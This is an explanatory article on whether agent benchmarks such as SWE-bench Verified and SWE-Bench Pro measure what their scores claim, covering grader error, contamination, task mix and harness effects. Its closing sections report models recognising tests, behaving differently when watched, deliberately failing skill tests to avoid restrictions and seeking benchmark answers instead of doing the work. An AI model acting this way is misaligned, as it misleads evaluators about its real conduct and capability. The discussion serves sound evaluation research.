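# Dataset validity for agent benchmarks: whether a fixed test set measures the capability it claims to measure

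## What an agent benchmark is and what its score is meant to show

An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a procedure for grading them, that researchers use to measure what an AI agent can do. An agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps with tools such as a terminal or a web browser. The score people usually quote is the pass rate, the share of tasks the agent completed, and they read it as evidence of a capability such as software engineering or customer service. AI companies report pass rates when they announce new models. Some also use them to judge risk. OpenAI, for example, uses a coding benchmark as one way to track how far its models can act on their own, according to its *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024).

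An agent benchmark score describes a model together with its harness (or scaffold), the software that gives the model tools, instructions and limits during a run. A grader then turns the finished run into a score. Changing the harness alone can change the score substantially. In August 2024, OpenAI found that public results for GPT-4 on one set of 300 coding tasks ranged from a 2.7% pass rate with an early harness built around file retrieval to 28.3% with a harness called CodeR.

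The SWE-bench family of coding benchmarks is the easiest place to study whether a score means what people take it to mean, because researchers have audited it more thoroughly than any other.

### One task, from issue to verdict

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) takes its tasks from the history of open-source projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A user who finds a bug files an issue. A developer answers with a pull request, a proposed change to the code that often includes new tests to show that the change works, and the project's maintainers merge it. For each task, Jimenez and colleagues restored the project to its state before the fix and set the new tests aside.

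One task comes from an issue in sympy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. A user reports that the function `kernS` crashes on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`, with an error about a variable that has no value yet. The agent gets the text of the issue and a copy of the whole repository. Issues in the benchmark average 195 words and repositories average 438,000 lines, so much of the work is finding the few relevant lines. A typical agent searches for the function, runs the failing example, edits a file, runs the example again and submits a patch, which lists the lines to add and remove.

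The grader then restores the repository to its starting state, applies the patch and runs tests the agent has never seen. The new test for the sympy task calls `kernS` on the user's example and compares the result with the correct expression. Jimenez and colleagues call this a fail-to-pass test, because it fails on the old code and must pass on the patched code. The grader also runs pass-to-pass tests, which passed before the patch and must still pass, to catch a patch that fixes one bug but introduces another. The agent gets credit for the task only if every test in both groups passes. On a set of 500 tasks, each solved task adds 0.2 percentage points to the score, so a score of 80% means 400 solved tasks.

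The task is stored with the developer's own fix, called the reference solution (in coding benchmarks, the gold patch). The grader doesn't compare the agent's patch with it, so the agent can fix the bug in a different way. Whether a different but correct fix passes depends on the tests, which a developer wrote to check one particular fix.

A task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn shows the trouble this can cause. A user points out that a function ignores one of its settings, `copy`. To pass the hidden test, the function must issue a deprecation warning in the exact wording that the developers chose in a discussion the agent can't read. An agent could make the setting work, which seems a sensible fix, and still fail. OpenAI judged the task nearly impossible, but it counts as much toward the pass rate as the sympy task.

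### From SWE-bench to SWE-Bench Pro

The original SWE-bench began with about 93,000 pull requests in 12 Python projects. Jimenez and colleagues kept the 11,407 that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that touched test files. They then ran each candidate's tests before and after applying the reference solution, and kept the 2,294 tasks that installed and had at least one test that went from failing to passing. The best model in the 2023 paper, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of them. A search program picked the files and Claude 2 wrote each patch in one go, so it was not working as an agent.

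SWE-bench Verified followed in August 2024. OpenAI and the SWE-bench team had 93 software developers review 1,699 of the original tasks, with three developers per task, and dropped any task in which even one of them found a serious flaw. This removed 68.3% of the tasks reviewed, and 500 of the remaining tasks became the new set. GPT-4o, with the best open-source harness for each set, scored 16% on the original and 33.2% on Verified. An easier mix of tasks may explain part of the rise, but pass rates also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which would be expected if the original set contained many tasks that no agent could pass.

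SWE-bench Verified became the standard score to report in model announcements. In February 2026, when the best score was 80.9%, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting it because an audit had found faulty tests and models that could reproduce solutions from memory. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

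Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) built *SWE-Bench Pro* to test agents on longer and more commercial work. It has 731 public tasks, 858 tasks held back to check for overfitting, and 276 tasks from startups' private code. The average reference solution changes 107.4 lines in 4.1 files, compared with 32.8 lines in 1.7 files in the original SWE-bench. People also rewrote each issue, added a list of requirements and, where the tests call a function by name, gave the name. This spares agents the kind of trap in the scikit-learn task, but it also means, as Deng and colleagues acknowledge, that the results measure an agent's ability to carry out a change described in detail rather than its ability to resolve ambiguity.

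The SWE-bench website also lists Lite (300 tasks, cheaper to run), Multilingual (300 tasks in nine programming languages) and Multimodal (480 issues with images or other visual elements). A reported SWE-bench score is incomplete without the name of the version used.

### Validity belongs to the interpretation

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports an interpretation of a score. In the theory that psychologists developed for testing people, validity is a property of the interpretation, although people often call a dataset valid. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) wrote in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

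They imagined a test X whose scores correlate at .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweaty palms. But a psychologist who says X measures proneness to anxiety has to rule out other explanations, such as that X measures academic ambition, by showing that X correlates with other signs of anxiety and not with signs of ambition.

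Concluding that "this agent can fix bugs" because "the hidden tests passed on 400 of 500 tasks" is the same kind of step, since it interprets a recorded result as an ability. The same 500 tasks may be good enough to show that one harness beats another with the same model, but provide very little evidence of how an agent would handle a bank's forty-year-old payment system.

*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) describes two ways that test scores can be misinterpreted. A test can leave out important parts of the ability (construct underrepresentation), or its scores can depend on things other than the ability (construct-irrelevant variance). The second problem can make a test too hard for some people, as when a test of subject knowledge demands too much reading skill, or too easy, as when a musician in a sight-reading exam already knows the piece. In the same way, the scikit-learn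 task is too hard, and a task whose solution was in a model's training data is too easy for that model.

Messick warned that people can disagree about what is irrelevant to the ability a test measures. Working out what a vague issue calls for is part of software engineering, but it is irrelevant to a claim about writing correct patches. Whether the added requirements in SWE-Bench Pro make its scores more valid therefore depends on which ability the scores are meant to measure.

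### The chain from a run to real work

Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, turned this outlook into a procedure. An evaluator writes out the interpretation of a score as an argument, with every inference and the assumptions behind it, and then judges whether the argument is complete and the assumptions plausible. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to Kane's method, names four inferences: scoring (from an observation to a score), generalisation (from the score to performance in the test setting as a whole), extrapolation (to performance in the real world) and implications (to a decision).

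For agent benchmarks, it helps to treat capability as a separate step, because people make claims about capability. The chain of inference then goes from a single run to a verdict, from the verdicts to the task domain (all the tasks of that kind that the makers could have picked), from the task domain to a capability, and from the capability to performance in use. A decision to buy, deploy or regulate is a further step.

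Each link needs its own evidence. The verdict needs checks on the grader. The step to the task domain needs content evidence, which Cronbach and Meehl describe as defining a universe of items and sampling from it systematically. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer on Kane's method, adds that the sample must be large enough. The classic evidence for the step to a capability is convergent, meaning that scores should agree with other measures of the same capability and agree less with measures of something else. The last link depends on whether the score forecasts performance in deployment, which Caban (2026) treats under predictive evidence in *Measurement Without Validity*, a paper that applies these ideas to agents.

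*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) names two validity conditions for individual tasks. Outcome validity means that the grader's verdict correctly shows whether the agent solved the task. It fails when the grader accepts a wrong solution (a false pass) or rejects a correct one (a false fail). Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the target capability. It fails when the task is impossible or when a shortcut lets an agent pass without the capability. In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, some airline tasks ask for something the rules forbid, and the correct response is to leave the booking unchanged. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. Of the ten popular agent benchmarks they checked, seven had flaws in task validity and seven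 in outcome validity.

Both conditions apply to each task separately. All 500 tasks in a set could meet them and still cover only a narrow area of programming, so meeting the conditions does not replace content evidence.

Strength in one link also does not make up for weakness in another. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) quotes Kane on this point and adds a difficulty specific to AI, where different groups study different links. For example, one group might audit the tests while another studies agents at work with a newer model in a different harness. Both studies can be sound even if their findings cannot be combined. Caban illustrates roughly how losses build up. If a process loses 30% of the valid signal when people make the tasks, 20% when software simulates the users and 25% at grading, it keeps 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75, or 42%. This explains why three tolerable weaknesses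 can together produce a poor measurement. Caban calls the model a heuristic, which seems right, because nobody has a unit for valid signal and the losses may not be independent.

### How often benchmark makers supply the evidence

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 papers that introduced a benchmark for language models. The papers were drawn from 46,114 published up to 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, a language model screened out most of those, and human reviewers made the final selection. Twenty-nine experts then answered a fixed list of questions about each paper, covering the phenomenon it set out to measure, the tasks and metric it used, and the claims it made.

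Of the papers, 78.2% defined the phenomenon, though nearly half of those definitions were contested. The later steps in the chain were weaker. Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks. In 12.3% of cases the makers used only data that was easy to get, and in another 27.0% they used some. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. While 53.4% offered some evidence of construct validity, 31.2% compared their results with a more realistic setting, and that comparison is roughly the evidence needed for the last step.

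Bean and colleagues drew eight recommendations from this:

1. Define the phenomenon, and say what falls outside it.
2. Measure that phenomenon and nothing else.
3. Build a representative set of tasks.
4. Admit the limits of reused data.
5. Prepare for exposure.
6. Compare models with proper statistics.
7. Analyse the errors.
8. Justify the claim to validity.

They apply the list to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and conclude that its scores are generally valid as a measure of performance on school mathematics. Using the scores to make claims about "logical reasoning" requires more evidence than the benchmark provides.

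The review has limits as evidence about agents. It covers peer-reviewed conference papers, so it misses much of what companies release on their own, and code generation made up only 5.7% of the phenomena. When two reviewers coded the same paper, their agreement was moderate (0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The figures describe habits across the field and can't be used to judge whether a particular benchmark is sound.

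For coding agents, *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (2026) finds much the same gap between what benchmarks are said to measure and what they contain. It lists "software engineering capability" as the construct for several recent benchmarks and "bug fixing" or command-line use for others, and notes that none of these scopes covers the full range of a software engineer's work. Treating a pass rate as a measure of broad engineering capability requires evidence that the tasks and grading cover that capability.

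### "It scores 80% on SWE-bench Verified, so it can fix bugs in our code"

A manager might well say this sentence in a meeting. It contains the whole chain.

| Link | What has to be true | Evidence for it | What could break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to verdict | The hidden tests pass when, and only when, the agent fixed the bug | Expert review of the tests; extra tests; repeated runs | False passes; false fails; tests that fail at random |
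| Verdicts to task domain | The 500 tasks stand for issues of this kind | Content evidence: a defined domain, a sampling plan, error bars | Twelve Python projects; many tiny fixes; tasks lost in screening; tuning on the same 500 tasks |
| Task domain to capability | The agent passes because it can fix bugs | Convergent evidence: similar results on other bug-fixing tasks and on new ones | Shortcuts; solutions in the training data; help specific to one harness |
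| Capability to our code | Skill on those projects carries over to ours | Predictive evidence: results on our own past issues, changes that our reviewers accept | Private code; other languages; vague requests; stricter reviewers; a different harness |

OpenAI estimates that 196 of the 500 tasks would take an experienced developer less than 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour. Deng and colleagues counted 161 tasks whose solutions change just one or two lines. If most of a company's bugs are about that size, the set may represent them tolerably well. Otherwise, an average over all 500 tasks is the wrong figure to use.

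The word "our" matters most, and there is direct evidence that scores on public code may not carry over to a company's own code. In the September 2025 tests of SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public tasks and 15.7% of the tasks from startups' private code. Claude Sonnet 4 fell further, from 42.7% to 9.1%. The two models were almost level on public code but clearly apart on private code, so the public score was a poor guide even for choosing between them. The private code may be harder, or the models may have benefited from seeing the public code in training, but the drop alone doesn't show which. Anyone who wants to repair the benchmark needs to know the cause, though it hardly matters to the manager.

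Acceptance rates among human maintainers suggest the same thing. *Position* (2026), a paper on the gap between coding benchmarks and agents at work, cites acceptance rates of 35–64% for pull requests that agents wrote on GitHub, compared with scores above 70% on Verified. The tasks and judges differ, so the gap between these figures does not measure error. *Position* also criticizes the use of a single pass rate that combines the effects of model and harness. A company that runs the model in a different harness can't infer its performance from the benchmark score alone, even if the company's code resembles the benchmark's.

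The manager's sentence needs very little defence if it means only that, in this harness, the agent made the hidden tests pass on 400 of 500 screened issues from public Python projects. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a more general inference has to meet stronger conditions and needs more evidence.

### Where a gain in score can come from

Many disputes about benchmarks concern a change in a score. In the six months before February 2026 the best result on Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9%, or by 30 tasks. A gain like that can have six sources:

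- capability: the new agent fixes bugs that the old one could not;
- grader error: the tests wrongly accept or reject a different share of its solutions;
- shortcuts: it passes more tasks without the capability they are meant to test;
- exposure (also called contamination): its training data held more of the tasks or their solutions;
- adaptive overfitting: its developers kept choosing and tuning versions by their results on the same test set;
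- chance: another run, or another sample of tasks, would have come out differently.

For grader error one can write the arithmetic down. Let *p* be the share of tasks the agent really solves, *f* the share of correct solutions that the tests reject, and *g* the share of wrong solutions that they accept. The observed pass rate is then

$S = p(1-f) + (1-p)g$

Suppose a grader rejects a fraction *f* of correct solutions and accepts a fraction *g* of incorrect ones. If both rates are the same for every agent, the observed gain between two agents is (1 − *f* − *g*) times the real one. With *f* at 10% and *g* at 20%, a real rise from 80% to 90% appears as a rise from 76% to 83%, which understates the gain by 3 percentage points.

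The pass rate can also change because the error rates change. If *p* stays at 80% and *f* falls from 10% to 5%, the pass rate rises from 76% to 80%, although the agent fixes no more bugs than before. Exposure can lower *f* in this way. An agent that remembers the wording of the warning in the scikit-learn task passes a test that an equally able agent fails, and OpenAI reported evidence of this effect on Verified. The six sources therefore interact, and nobody can work out each one's share from the pass rate.

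Chance is the easiest explanation to assess. A score of 80% on 500 tasks has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. The difference between 74.9% and 80.9% has a standard error of about 2.6 points if the two results are treated as independent samples, and somewhat less in a task-by-task comparison if the two agents tend to pass the same tasks. The six-point difference is more than twice its standard error, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, though it could plausibly explain a two-point gain.

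The other sources require different checks. Experts who read the hidden tests can find grader error. Running an agent that does nothing, or one that only tries to exploit the grader, shows how much of the score shortcuts can earn. A model that reproduces a reference solution from the task's number was very probably trained on that solution. Adaptive overfitting shows up when a tuned agent does worse on a held-out set of comparable tasks that its developers never had, though if those tasks come from public code, exposure to it in training can still inflate the score. A fresh set, which the makers build by the same procedure after the models finish training, removes both effects, so it can't show how much each contributed. The part of a gain that remains after all these checks is the best available estimate of a gain in capability, at least on tasks like the ones in the set.

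## Choosing tasks that represent real use

A benchmark score is evidence about how an agent performs on tasks like those in the test set. How well those tasks represent real use depends on how the benchmark's makers chose them and whether the agent works under similar conditions in testing and in use. Makers can treat the choice as a sampling problem with four steps: define the population of real tasks, find a source to sample from, compare the benchmark's mix of tasks with that source, and then reweight the results or collect more tasks.

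### Defining the population and finding a source

The population is every task that the score should cover. For a manager who wants an agent to fix bugs in the company's code, it might be every bug report that the company's developers would hand to an agent over the next year. The definition must specify what counts as one task, who writes the requests and which tasks are excluded, such as emergencies that require access to live customer data. Without a written definition, nobody can tell whether the benchmark is missing a type of task.

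Benchmark makers can draw tasks at random from a record of real tasks, but every such record leaves something out. A company's issue tracker lacks the requests that developers type straight into a chat window, and a log of agent sessions contains only the tasks that people already thought worth giving to an agent. Public logs are also limited to what users chose to share. OpenAI noted that people may have kept sensitive conversations out of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and that its older conversations may not reflect how people use AI today. Private logs avoid some of these problems, but outsiders can't inspect them. For example, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *RealSWE* that the maker of the coding tool Cursor built CursorBench partly from real sessions and keeps it closed.

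To compare a benchmark's mix of tasks with the mix in its source, the makers draw a random sample from the source, perhaps 200 tasks, and sort it by features that probably affect success, such as the kind of change, its size, the programming language, and how much the request spells out. They sort the benchmark's tasks the same way and compare the share in each category. Having two people sort some of the same tasks helps expose vague categories, which can shift the shares as much as a real difference can.

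### Reweighting a score

If the shares differ, an evaluator can estimate the pass rate in deployment from results that already exist:

$S_{\text{use}} = \sum_k w_k\,p_k$

Here $w_k$ is the share of deployment tasks of type *k*, and $p_k$ is the agent's pass rate on that type in the benchmark. Suppose a benchmark has three types of task.

| Task type | Share of benchmark | Share of deployment | Pass rate |
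|---|---|---|---|
| Small bug fixes | 70% | 20% | 90% |
| New features | 20% | 30% | 60% |
| Large changes across many files | 10% | 50% | 30% |

The benchmark score is 0.70 × 90 + 0.20 × 60 + 0.10 × 30 = 78%. With the deployment shares, it is 0.20 × 90 + 0.30 × 60 + 0.50 × 30 = 51%. The agent is the same in both calculations, so the 27-point difference comes entirely from the mix of tasks.

The second number is also less precise. If the benchmark has 500 tasks, only 50 are large changes, and they now carry half the weight, so the standard error rises from about 1.6 percentage points to about 3.6. Adding more large changes to the set would help much more than rerunning the same tasks. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that enough reruns can measure the benchmark's own average to any desired precision, but the mix of tasks in the population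 stays unknown.

Reweighting fails for a task type that the benchmark lacks, because there is no pass rate to multiply by its share. If the benchmark in the example had no large changes, the other two types would contribute 36 points and the missing half could contribute anything from 0 to 50, so the pass rate in deployment could be anywhere from 36% to 86%. An evaluator who drops the missing type and rescales the rest gets 72%, but this assumes that the agent does as well on large changes as on the other tasks, which is far from true in the example.

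Even a benchmark with the right types of task can misrepresent real use if its tasks differ from real tasks of the same type. A small bug fix in a famous open-source project may be easier than one in a company's undocumented billing system, and reweighting the types can't correct for that. Finer categories help, but they soon leave too little data in each. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates a closely related problem, in which evaluators correct an automated grader's errors separately for each of 48 kinds of run. With 600 human labels, the kinds that had enough labels made up only 20.9% of the target population on average, and the resulting estimate was off by 0.188 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 4,800 labels it was still off by 0.077. Labelling a random 12% of the runs in the target population, and combining those labels with the automated verdicts, cut the error to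 about 0.02. Even when a large benchmark already exists, it is therefore useful to draw at least some tasks at random from the target population.

The mix of tasks can also decide which agent comes first. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 77 everyday jobs, such as comparing products and planning trips. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for the best overall result, 54.55%, but GPT-5.6 Sol led on looking things up, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 tied for first on producing customized documents and tools. The five task types average only about 15 tasks each, so some of these leads could be luck. Still, someone who mostly wants facts looked up has little reason to choose an agent by its overall score.

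### What SWE-bench Verified contains

The SWE-bench makers started from a large pool of real pull requests, but their filters changed the mix. According to Brand and Denain (2025), *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, nearly half of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from one project, the web framework Django. The five largest of the twelve projects supply over 80% of the tasks, and the five smallest supply about 8%.

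Half the issues date from 2020 or earlier, and some were up to 12 years old at the time of the review. About 87% of the tasks are bug fixes, 9% are feature requests and 4% are refactorings, which reorganize code without changing what it does. Tasks that the annotators expected to take less than 15 minutes involve changing an average of 5 lines of code, those of up to an hour 14 lines, and those of one to four hours 50 lines. The annotators expected only three tasks to take more than four hours.

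These time estimates may be too low. When the evaluation group METR had engineers fix four of the tasks labeled "under 15 minutes", the fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four tasks are too few to correct the estimates, but they are a reason not to take the labels literally.

Brand and Denain attribute the tasks' small size to how they were selected. A pull request entered the pool only if it changed the project's tests, which favours small, isolated bugs. Human reviewers later removed issues with an unclear scope, although a developer who knew the project might have resolved some of them. Both filters made grading more reliable but moved the set further from ordinary engineering work, where requests are vaguer and developers also design new features.

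A company can reweight the results to match its own mix of work, but only if the benchmark has enough tasks of each type. If a third of the company's work is refactoring, the benchmark has only about 20 relevant tasks. A 50% pass rate on 20 tasks has a standard error of 11 points, which makes it too imprecise to be of much use. If the company writes Java, the benchmark has no relevant tasks at all. Brand and Denain rightly interpret a near-perfect score narrowly, as strong evidence that models can fix small and medium issues in Python repositories by themselves.

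### Mapping benchmarks to occupations

For claims about work in general, the labour market is a natural source of data. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, to all 1,016 occupations in the United States, using O\*NET, a government database that breaks each occupation into tasks and activities. GPT-5 read a sample of 10,288 benchmark tasks and matched each one to kinds of work (domains) and activities (skills). In a check of 90 tasks, agreement between two human annotators and the model was 90.9% for domains and 89.3% for skills. Wang and colleagues then compared the number of benchmark tasks in each domain with the number of people employed there and their total pay.

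Benchmark tasks cluster in computer and mathematical work, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Other fields get little attention even though most of their work happens on a computer. An estimated 88% of management work is digital, but only 1.4% of benchmark tasks involve it. For legal work the figures are 70% and 0.3%, and for architecture and engineering they are 71% and 0.7%. The benchmarks mostly test getting information and working with computers. Almost none of the tasks involve working with other people, which is part of most jobs. Wang and colleagues attribute this pattern largely to benchmark makers preferring tasks that are easy to describe and check.

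A large benchmark doesn't necessarily cover many kinds of work. WebShop has 12,251 online shopping tasks but covers only 8.7% of work domains, while GDPval, OpenAI's set of 220 professional tasks, covers 47.8%, which is tied for the highest figure. SWE-bench covers 13.0%. These percentages overstate coverage, because they count a domain as covered if even one task involves it.

US employment is also only one possible reference population. People may give agents far more programming work than the job statistics suggest, and a heavy share of coding tasks is appropriate for a company that sells a coding agent. The study is most useful for showing where evidence is missing. For example, predictions about managers or lawyers that cite agent benchmarks rely on very few relevant tasks.

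Some benchmark makers have begun to weight their tasks by economic importance. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark in which agents operate ordinary desktop software, assigns each of its 108 tasks to a family of occupations and weights it by a proxy for that family's contribution to GDP. The assignments follow fixed rules about keywords, applications and activities, which the makers wrote with help from GPT-5.5. They mark an assignment as low-confidence when a task, such as tidying files, could belong to several occupations. The weights help by making the intended population of tasks explicit, but they can't make up for having few tasks in a job family. Spread evenly over the 23 job families in O\*NET, 108 tasks would come to fewer than five each.

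### Wording and missing context

Even a perfectly representative mix of tasks can give misleading results if the agent receives them in an unrealistic form. A GitHub issue is usually a careful report written for strangers, whereas a developer at work may give an agent only a one-line request.

In *Saving SWE-Bench* (2025), Garg, Steenhoek and Huang at Microsoft rewrote benchmark issues as chat requests, following patterns from real developer sessions. Kim and colleagues note that the rewriting changed both the style of the issues and the information in them, so it can't show which change affects the score.

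Kim and colleagues compared real requests to coding agents with the issues in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. The real requests came from SWE-chat, a public set of more than 6,000 sessions between developers and coding agents. They kept 718 opening requests that a person had written and that called for work on code. In 88% of these, the developer stated only the problem, sometimes with a minor extra such as a link. The same was true of only 7% of the benchmark issues. The real requests were also mostly casual (87%), while the benchmark issues were mostly formal (94%).

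They then used GPT-5.4 to rewrite the requests in 381 benchmark tasks, making several versions of each while keeping the code to be fixed and the reference solution the same. All seven models they tested solved fewer tasks when the requests matched real ones in content and style. The drop averaged 6.4 percentage points and ranged from 4.0 to 8.0. One model, MiMo V2.5 Pro, rose from fourth place to second.

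When Kim and colleagues removed the description of the desired behaviour from bug reports, four models' average solve rate fell by 8.0 points. Removing the steps to reproduce the bug, the details of the user's system and other extras lowered it by only 1.8 points in total. For feature requests, removing the reason for wanting the feature lowered the rate by 3.4 points on average, though the effect was clear for only one model. Casual wording by itself made no significant difference.

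Part of the 6.4-point drop may come from the grader rather than from worse engineering. A bare request leaves more choices open, and a sensible choice may fail the hidden tests, as with the warning in the scikit-learn task. The experiment also left out the strongest models available at the time, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, which may be better at guessing what a user wants.

### Interaction, budget and length

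Users can also answer questions and complain about the first attempt, but SWE-bench allows neither. *Asuka-Bench* (2026) gives coding agents an incomplete request for each of 50 projects and then returns feedback over several rounds. GPT-5.4 fixed 62.6% of the tasks it had failed in the first round when given a second, and Qwen3.5-Plus fixed 45.8% of those it had failed. The benefit of a second round depends on the quality of the feedback, which varies a great deal among real users. But a single-attempt score doesn't measure how well a model responds to feedback, which matters in real use, and it may understate some models more than others.

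SWE-bench issues contain more information than most users provide, which raises scores, but the agent cannot ask questions, which lowers them. There is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out.

Scores also depend on how much computation an agent is allowed to use. GPT-6 Sol passed 29.87% of Huang and colleagues' everyday tasks at its lowest effort setting and 45.45% at its highest, a bigger gap than many of those between competing models. A company that plans to run an agent cheaply should look for its score at a low effort setting. Epoch AI reports on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that scores rose significantly when it upgraded the harness, test environments and token limits for its own runs in February 2026. Because all three changed together, we can't tell how much of the rise came from the token limits.

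The harness can change the ranking too. *ClawShiftBench* (2026) tested seven models on the same 50 tasks in a simplified stand-in harness and in three target harnesses. The models' success rates in the stand-in differed from those in the target harnesses by 44 percentage points on average. A single correction for all cases reduced the average error to 18 points, but such a correction can't change the models' order. Depending on the target harness, 6 to 8 of the 21 pairs of models ranked in the opposite order from the stand-in. An evaluator who can't sample real tasks can at least run the benchmark in the harness that people will use.

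Task length is harder to fix, because long tasks cost more to build, run and grade. Wang and colleagues split agents' recorded runs into meaningful steps, such as changing the layout of a document, and counted the steps per task. Outside computing, business and office work, few tasks had more than six steps. Even in software engineering, where agents have the most practice, success fell sharply as the number of steps grew. An average score on short tasks therefore can't show how well an agent would do on a project that takes a team two weeks.

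### Why scores can be too high or too low

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that benchmarks can understate agents' capabilities as well as overstate them.

They argue that scores can be too high because a computer can grade only precisely specified tasks, which are also easy to train on. Developers now train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at large numbers of tasks, and those tasks increasingly resemble benchmark tasks. A model can therefore become very good at such tasks without improving equally elsewhere, even if it has never seen the test set. The benchmark also leaves out much of the mess of real work, such as unclear requests and changing surroundings.

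Benchmark scores can be too low because a benchmark has to be affordable, and agents might do more with a larger budget. Anthropic spent about $20,000 on one experiment in which Claude agents built a C compiler, which is too expensive to repeat for hundreds of tasks. Agents also fail for reasons that have little to do with the capability under test, such as meeting a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep software out), exceeding a limit on requests or getting stuck on a badly built web form. A person could clear one of these obstacles in a minute, but couldn't do it for hundreds of automated runs.

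This argument rests on a distinction between two questions. One is how often an agent succeeds on a typical task, which requires many tasks to answer. The other is what an agent can achieve at best, with a large budget and some help, which requires only a few difficult ones. Kapoor and colleagues care most about the second question, because what agents can do today at great expense may soon be cheap and common, and governments and companies need time to prepare. They propose "open-world evaluations", which use a few long tasks in real settings, such as their own test of whether an agent could publish an iPhone app. Humans help when the agent hits an incidental obstacle, and evaluators read the agent's logs closely.

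It can be hard to decide which obstacles are incidental. Someone who asks whether AI could ever book travel without supervision may reasonably solve the CAPTCHA for the agent, but a travel company whose agents will meet CAPTCHAs every day should count the failure, because its customers will experience it too. A score that includes the failure can therefore understate what the agent is able to do and still accurately reflect how it will perform for the company. This is another reason to define the population of tasks first, including the conditions in which they arrive.

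Kapoor and colleagues accept that their alternative has drawbacks. With only a few runs, luck can matter more than the difference between two agents, so the method can't rank them. One success is also weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed, and human help makes it harder to judge how much the agent did alone. For deciding what to buy or comparing models, a benchmark with a suitable mix of tasks is still better.

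### Models that recognise a test

A realistic task may still contain signs that it is a test, such as an invented company name, an oddly tidy folder or a request that no user would make. Many current models detect these signs, and if they then act differently, the score reflects behaviour that users won't see.

The simplest way to measure how often a model recognises a test is to count how often it says so in its written reasoning. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, cite results from Apollo Research, an AI safety group, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this in up to a third of runs in tests for scheming. The count is a minimum, since a model can recognise a test without writing it down.

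In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked nine leading models to classify 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources as tests or real use. They reported the results as AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The highest score was 0.83 over all transcripts and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work.

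Li and colleagues refined this method. Their set has 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. They assembled 20 questions, four of them from Needham and colleagues, such as whether the conversation seems to serve a practical purpose or to measure performance. For each model, they selected up to five of these questions by trying them on a fifth of the data. A transcript's score is the share of the selected questions to which the model answers "test". Across 12 models, AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

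The numbers depend on the method. On transcripts from a small version of SWE-bench, GPT-5.4 almost always answered "test" when asked where the conversation came from, but almost never when asked about the conversation's motivation. The two answers are compatible, because a SWE-bench issue is a genuine bug report that now serves as a test. The model that wrote the real-use transcripts also mattered. Every judge found those by Claude Opus 4.5 the most natural, and which model wrote the transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in scores. A careless mix of transcripts can therefore change which model appears best at spotting tests.

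Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, since a model that can't tell a test from real use when asked probably won't do so by itself. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which they acknowledge nobody has tested. Another weakness, according to Anthropic, is that nobody knows how well calibrated models are when they judge realism. Its researchers instead put a test transcript next to a real one and measure how often the test transcript is judged more realistic. This gives test makers a figure they can try to improve, with real use as the standard.

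### Skill and behaviour

Whether an agent recognises that it is being tested matters less when the test measures skill than when it measures behaviour. An agent that fixes a difficult bug has shown that it can, whether or not it knew about the test. Kapoor and colleagues used this reasoning when they told their app-building agent that it was being evaluated.

Tests of behaviour measure what a model chooses to do, such as whether it deletes files without permission or lies about a mistake. If a model recognises that it is being tested, its good conduct is weak evidence that it behaves well elsewhere, just as a driver's speed beside a police car is weak evidence of their usual speed. OpenAI and Apollo Research wrote in March 2026 that models' awareness of being tested had already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

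A model could fail a skill test on purpose if it believed that a high score would lead to restrictions, so a failure is less informative than a success. A model that recognises a public benchmark could also look for the answers instead of doing the work, and then even a success doesn't demonstrate the skill. Checking the logs for these two problems is enough for most skill tests. Makers of a behaviour test should report how recognisable the test is along with the result.

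### Tests built from real traffic

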